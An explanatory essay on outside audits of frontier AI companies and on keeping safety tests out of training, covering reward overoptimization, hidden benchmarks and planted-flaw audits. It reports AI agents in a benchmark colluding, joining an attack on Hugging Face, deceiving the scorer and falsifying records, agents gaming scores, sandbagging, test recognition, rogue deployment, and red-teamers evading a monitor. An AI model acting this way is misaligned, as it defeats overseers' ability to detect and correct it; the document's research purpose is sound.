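A benchmark measures how well a model answers a set of questions. It cannot show whether the developer has a more capable unreleased model, whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring software, or what its managers knew when they approved a launch. An outsider has to examine internal models, records and decisions to learn these things, and usually needs the developer's permission to do so.

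Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models illustrates what such access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that Anthropic gave to METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

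The public sentence was accurate, so only someone who had seen the private figures could have found fault with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Four levels of assurance

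*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how audits of the most advanced AI developers might work. The auditor would verify the company's safety and security claims, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released. Auditors may therefore need to interview staff and examine the insides of models, training records, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions.

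Some audits justify more confidence than others, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides; the best of current practice | Mainly the properties of a particular system | A starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
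| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all the relevant systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect a company that is trying to mislead | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The main difference between the levels is how much the auditor has to trust the developer. If a developer switched off its monitoring software for a week and then deleted that week from the records it shows the auditor, an auditor at the lowest level might never notice. To rule this out, the auditor would presumably need records that the developer could not have altered, and nobody has yet worked out how to get these for every part of an AI company.

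An audit also goes out of date quickly, sometimes within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to be published with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews with extra checks after a launch or a serious incident, and with automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

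Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain if companies commissioned more of it. This is a reason for some caution about their case for auditing in general, but it also makes it easier to believe their admission that the two highest levels are out of reach. They do recommend funding research to make those levels achievable.

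### From testing models to reviewing companies

Outside testing began as a short exercise before a model's release. When OpenAI was preparing its o1 model in 2024, Apollo Research tested it for scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims, and METR tested how well it could work without supervision and do AI research. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it reports such findings in its system cards, its published documents on new models, "where possible and relevant". The company therefore decided which findings were relevant. Some of METR's earlier agreements with companies also required it to submit its reports for approval.

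METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examines Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as well as Anthropic's argument that these models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. METR (2026) did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR published its assessments of both the original and the revised version.

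In May 2026, METR reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no". METR said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed in the end because the conclusion was supported by its own tests and by the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field.

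METR's agreement with Anthropic might have suggested leniency on its own, but METR's reasoning was quite severe. However, METR was commenting on a case that Anthropic had built. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### The Frontier Risk Report

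For its next project, METR chose the questions itself and examined four companies at once. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

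METR asked whether the agents had the means and motive to start a rogue deployment, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected this to change considerably within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR regarded as a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. But they had other ways to influence what appeared:

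- Any company could leave silently at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it thought the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

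METR disclosed all of this itself, and said that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected both the project's design and its smaller decisions. The most serious weakness is probably that a company could have seen a damaging draft and withdrawn without readers finding out. Readers who see four companies named cannot tell whether a fifth took part. NIST's face recognition tests do not let a vendor withdraw silently once it has handed over its software.

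### The half-redacted assessment

METR's access increased again that autumn. It spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to find out how quickly the company was improving its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic seemed to be improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, and METR thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

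METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what caused the acceleration would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster and worsen the risk METR was worried about.

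His argument is reasonable, but it would justify hiding almost any detail of how a company makes progress, and outsiders cannot judge whether a particular redaction protects the public or only the company. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. News that its research was speeding up might please investors but alarm regulators, so it is unclear which conclusion the company would have preferred. A second reviewer with access to the unredacted evidence could check both METR's conclusions and Anthropic's redactions without revealing anything to competitors.

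### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to that of employees. These *embedded evaluators* would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trained them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders this access. Some banking regulators already have a similar arrangement, keeping permanent staff inside the largest banks.

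Both companies then had to negotiate terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, fearing for their trade secrets, but that Anthropic became more open during the talks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming; Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the numbers inside them.

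| Arrangement | What it covers | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Six people, continuing; roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic may redact narrowly defined categories, and METR may dispute this in public |
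| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | A review of one chapter, with more limited access | Anthropic must approve it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
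| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | One report, with redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); a second assessment, of monitoring, is still under discussion | One training run; saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
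| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings made public |

Anthropic plans three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less than METR but will also be able to publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

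The companies differ most in how they treat auditors' conversations with staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to tell METR's team whatever they would tell a colleague working on the same risks. Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

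Apollo Research also cannot publish something an employee has said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system failed for three days, Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If the logs are outside its agreed access, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule is fair to OpenAI because it keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep the facts of such a failure out unless Apollo can prove them another way.

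*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes "meta-transparency", Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, as an essential part of the agreement. Each Apollo report will list the questions that Apollo could not assess. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms. Transluce will publish what extra access it asked for, whether OpenAI agreed, and how any refusal affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

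These rights are useful because the company has a reason not to refuse a request if the evaluator can report the refusal. They are less useful if the evaluator does not know what to ask for. An evaluator who does not know that an internal database exists will not request it, so there will be no refusal to report.

### The argument over OpenAI's terms

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had promised more than it delivered. Altman had spoken in September of "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. He still welcomes the pilots and thinks the assessors were well chosen. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the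 broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought conversations with staff were important because outside researchers can learn from them what they are missing. Internal messages would also be useful, since employees write them to get their work done, not to persuade an auditor.

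The criticism was sharper because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for evaluators who investigated its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that nobody could tell him why they had to after Altman's promise.

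The people OpenAI dismissed have a grievance, and the company may have had good reasons that it cannot discuss. But they saw the negotiations from inside, and the published terms support their main point. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals show the danger of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he isn't a neutral observer either. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, an employee who knows about them will probably hesitate to tell an assessor something awkward, and no contract with the assessor can prevent that.

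OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will give some indication of whether OpenAI will accept more scrutiny than it did in the pilot.

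Confidentiality justifies some of these restrictions better than others. A company has good reason to keep its model designs out of a published report, and redaction can do that. Confidentiality seems a weaker reason for requiring a list of approved contacts, because assessors can sign the same non-disclosure agreements as employees, and Anthropic manages without such a list.

### How independent the evaluators are

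Donors fund METR, which takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and Transluce is taking none for its OpenAI pilot. This removes the incentive that made Gujarat's pollution auditors lenient towards the factories that hired them. But METR accepts free use of the companies' models, including for its own research and engineering. More importantly, it needs access, which a company can refuse to renew. A non-profit that built its reputation on examining AI companies from the inside could suffer as much from losing that access as an ordinary auditor would from losing a fee.

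Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has only authority that Anthropic can take away, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks rules like those for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

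Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since everything it can do at Anthropic depends on an agreement. The ties are also a concern, since sympathy alone seems to have distorted New York's exam marks. But Gyges goes too far in saying that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has publicly reported that Anthropic miscounted a survey, failed to support a safety conclusion and may have crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator that existed only to reassure people would hardly have published this. Each time, however, METR accepted Anthropic's view that the overall risk was low. Nobody yet knows whether it would publish as freely if it thought a company should stop work on a model.

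Goodfire has the clearest business conflict. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. A company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it, although, if the report is right, Goodfire was willing to give up a lot of money to stay separate. Its findings are also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its project is better described as contract research than as an audit. Such research can make models safer, but a regulator should give it less weight as outside confirmation that they are safe.

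The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI approves the individual members of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but a company could also use this power to keep out its most persistent critics. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, so that a company could not seek out an evaluator who asked for less. OpenAI has different terms with each of its four assessors.

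### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a further difficulty. An evaluator with access still has to find the right records, understand them and rule out other explanations. In METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, for example, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

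The volume of records is a problem even when every one of them is clear. If a model misbehaves in one transcript out of 10,000, and an evaluator reads n transcripts at random, the chance of seeing at least one example is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears in about one in 10,000 transcripts, an evaluator who reads 1,000 at random has a less than 10 per cent chance of finding an example. Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires reading about 30,000. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of work, or more than ten weeks for six people working full-time. Evaluators can improve their chances by searching for suspicious words or starting from the company's own alarms, but they may then miss whatever these methods were not designed to catch.

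Evaluators can also have AI agents do the reading. Three researchers did this when they spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' analyses were often missing details, wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Greenblatt was describing weaknesses in his own team's work. Evaluators who rely on agents should therefore check a random sample of the agents' readings by hand and publish the error rate. Using agents that the company under assessment did not make would also be prudent.

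Testing a safeguard directly can produce firmer evidence than reading about it. METR's *Updates* describes an exercise, published in October 2026, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks trying to get past the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally. They found several new vulnerabilities. Getting past a monitor is more informative than failing to, because the company cannot explain the result away as a matter of interpretation, while a failure may mean either that the monitor is sound or that the attacker was not good enough.

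### Rules on outside assessment

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. No court can enforce the pledge. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. The assessments may well satisfy the accord, whether or not they match Altman's earlier promise, because the pledge is so general that almost any outside assessment would fit it.

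The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to the developers' own tests. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. A developer can skip the independent tests if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched in good time and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a great deal while there are so few evaluators. The requirement is mainly about testing models, so a developer could meet it without letting anyone examine how its managers make decisions.

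Early versions of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have received some protection against lawsuits, a strong incentive to seek an outside assessment. But if developers can choose among several certifiers, the certifiers may compete on leniency, as credit rating agencies may have done. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it possible to remove bad auditors, but only if somebody detects them, as Gujarat's experience with certificates suggests.

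Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body, with standards approved by government, to inspect AI auditors and withdraw their accreditation when necessary. Their model is the board that oversees American company auditors. They also suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, and make it clearer which AI risks insurers will cover. Insurers would want accurate audits, as they want accurate crash tests, because they pay for the losses they cover.

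A government can also obtain evidence without the company's agreement. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over its AI. A judge in an American lawsuit can order a company to hand over internal messages and make its employees answer questions under oath, which is more than any of OpenAI's embedded assessors can do. But a lawsuit usually begins after the harm, and can take years.

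## Keeping safety tests out of training inside a laboratory

An independent outside assessor can still get a worthless result if the laboratory has already trained its model on the test. The laboratory's own training process is often what optimises against the measure, so the laboratory has to keep some safety tests out of it.

Suppose a laboratory finds that its model lies in 30 of 100 test conversations, and trains it on those conversations until it lies in none. The model may have become more honest in general, or only in conversations that resemble these 100. The score is perfect either way, so it is no longer evidence of general honesty.

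### Proxy and gold scores

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is only a *proxy* for what people want. Measuring how badly it can mislead would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its score as the truth, or *gold*:

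1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters (learned numbers), chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs.
2. Gao and colleagues used 90 per cent of these choices to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for checking them.
3. They optimised a language model against a proxy alone. One method was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy likes most.
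4. They recorded the gold score along the way but never optimised against it.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curve, they measured how far optimisation had moved the model's answers from those of the original model. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n−1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they fitted these formulas to the gold score R:

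Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold score peaks at 0.83 when d = 1.67, which corresponds to choosing from about 43 answers.

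| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

A developer who watched only the proxy would keep going to 60,000 answers and lose four-fifths of the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

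Larger proxies and more preference data both gave better gold scores. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty for moving too far from the original model did not improve the best trade-off. The penalty acted like stopping training earlier, and a developer can find the right stopping point only by checking a measure that was not used in training.

The gold score came from a model, so the experiment left out any difference between what people choose and what they want. The models also belonged to the GPT-3 family, which was too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

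They also left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified mathematical model. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

When data are the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. Collecting more preferences is therefore a slow way to make a proxy safe to optimise hard.

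Aouad and colleagues' experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root formula accounted for about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They also cite studies that found the same rise and fall in methods with no separate reward model. In other studies they cite, combining several reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

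### What the training process is allowed to see

In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, often another language model, scores a record of what the model being trained did, and the score helps to set the reward. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer, and safety staff monitor it for signs of cheating or deception. If the grader also rewards harmless-looking reasoning, training may teach the model to leave out the incriminating parts and misbehave anyway, and the monitoring results would then improve because staff could no longer detect the misbehaviour.

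A laboratory can keep its monitoring separate from training by showing graders the answers and actions but not the reasoning, and by keeping the monitor's alarms out of the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning of some recent models during training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no sign that the mistake had made the models harder to monitor. That is reassuring about those models, but a company that relies on this separation should have software check what each grader receives before a run starts.

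In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for what should happen before any of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. According to Bu Shuqing's (卜淑情) Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.

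All these people work for a company whose next product may depend on their answer. The arrangement probably protects better against honest mistakes than against commercial pressure, though every reviewer has a veto, so one stubborn person can block a decision.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Frequent checks catch problems early, but they also give a bad model more chances to pass. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 10 per cent chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the team trains ten versions, none of them any safer, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

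1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

If a team keeps trying new versions of a model until one passes a safety test, the pass becomes weaker evidence of safety, even if nobody trained on the test. The release decision therefore needs a separate set of tests, held by people outside the training team who log every use.

### Whether automated researchers saw their tests

The separation is harder to maintain when AI agents do the research, because they can try far more ideas than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small open models. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and submitted it to a separate program for scoring.

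| Test | What the agents saw | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks for each behaviour | Names and scores, but no test items | The target that the agents tried to improve |
| One further benchmark for each behaviour | Nothing, not even its name | Checking the top method, then choosing among the leading ones |
| Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour | No scores from it | Final test of the chosen method |

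The agents could not see the questions they were scored on, and the operating system blocked their access to the data for a further, hidden benchmark. But they did see their scores on the target benchmarks, for between 44 and 221 methods per behaviour, so the winning scores on those benchmarks are likely to be somewhat inflated. The hidden benchmark is a better guide, and on it the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. If the methods had no effect, and better and worse results were equally likely, the chance of ten out of ten would be about 1 in 1,000.

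Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to pick which method to test further, so they stopped treating it as the final test for that method. They used Petri instead, which they had not used to select anything. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and length of conversation. In a separate check, improvements made by agents that optimised against a single benchmark did not carry over to others, which is a good reason to train against several different tests as well as hiding one.

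A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported method. But the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents made little effort to avoid detection.

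The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the model's score on Petri, the same test used to measure the 65 per cent. This result is therefore much weaker evidence than the results for the small models, where the search did not use Petri.

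### Blind audits with a planted flaw

When a safety test finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound or the test may be poor. One way to check the test is a blind audit, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies it to models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do worse on a test than they could. Sandbagging matters because a model that hides a dangerous ability would get a reassuring result on a test of that ability.

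The organisers should include some models with no planted flaw, or a team that always reports a problem will appear to have a perfect record. They also need many rounds, because auditors who find eight flaws out of ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 50 to 94 per cent. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training, because the people who planted it had to think of it first. A good record in these games is therefore better evidence that auditors can find familiar kinds of flaw than that they can find unfamiliar ones. Auditors who do badly at finding planted flaws should not certify real models.

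### Models that recognise a test

Even when test questions are kept out of training, a model may notice signs that a situation is artificial and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Volkswagen's cars similarly emitted less pollution when their software detected a laboratory test. New questions would not expose this behaviour if they looked equally artificial.

Bu reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour when they do. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more likely to recognise tests. Both are sensible precautions, but a laboratory that keeps selecting models that show no sign of recognition may end up with models that recognise tests without any visible sign. The laboratory would need a measure of recognition that it never uses for selection.

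Records of real use are a valuable second source. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that behaved badly during limited use inside the company, in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to it. The model need not have recognised the tests for this to happen, since long tasks give a model more opportunities to do something unwanted.

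A model can also target the scoring system itself. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to obtain the answers.

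Many of these agents had been set tasks that mistakes in the benchmark had made impossible, so they could pass only by cheating. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer or alter the record. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check of the record. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified material, all of it on a small scale.

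The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because METR relied on AI agents to read the transcripts and OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. The main finding still means that protecting the answer key would not have been enough. The agents were trying to influence the scorer and the evidence it would read, so both need to be beyond the reach of the model under test. Removing impossible tasks beforehand would also have removed much of the incentive to do this, so errors in a benchmark are a safety problem as well as a source of wrong scores.

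### Fixing a failure that the tests have found

The obvious objection to this secrecy is that if a laboratory knows its model deceives people in certain situations, it would be perverse to leave the fault alone to keep a test clean. The laboratory could measure accurately how often the model deceives users, but the model would go on deceiving them.

The objection is right that the laboratory should fix the fault, but it can do so without using up all its evidence. It can train on one set of cases and judge the result on another:

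1. Collect as many examples of the failure as possible, and write new ones that produce it in different circumstances.
2. Group examples that resemble each other, and assign whole groups to either the training set or the test set. Splitting near-copies between the two would make the fix look better than it is.
3. Give the training team only the training set, and have other staff hold the test set.
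4. After the fix, run the test set along with something of a different kind, such as simulated conversations or a review of real use.
5. If the model fails, release those cases to the training team and write new ones for the next test.

The last step is expensive and tempting to skip, but testing repeatedly on the same cases would bring back adaptive overfitting.

The test set also has to be large enough to support the claim. If the model fails none of n independent test cases, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3/n. Sixty clean results are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 5 per cent, and showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. The cases must also resemble the situations that users will create.

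A laboratory may have only four or five real examples of a rare and serious failure. Holding back two of them for testing would weaken the fix and still prove very little. The laboratory would do better to train on all of them, restrict what the model is allowed to do, and say that it has no independent evidence yet that the fix works. Chen and colleagues suggest building software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. This could supply the missing test cases, provided that the people who train the model don't see them.
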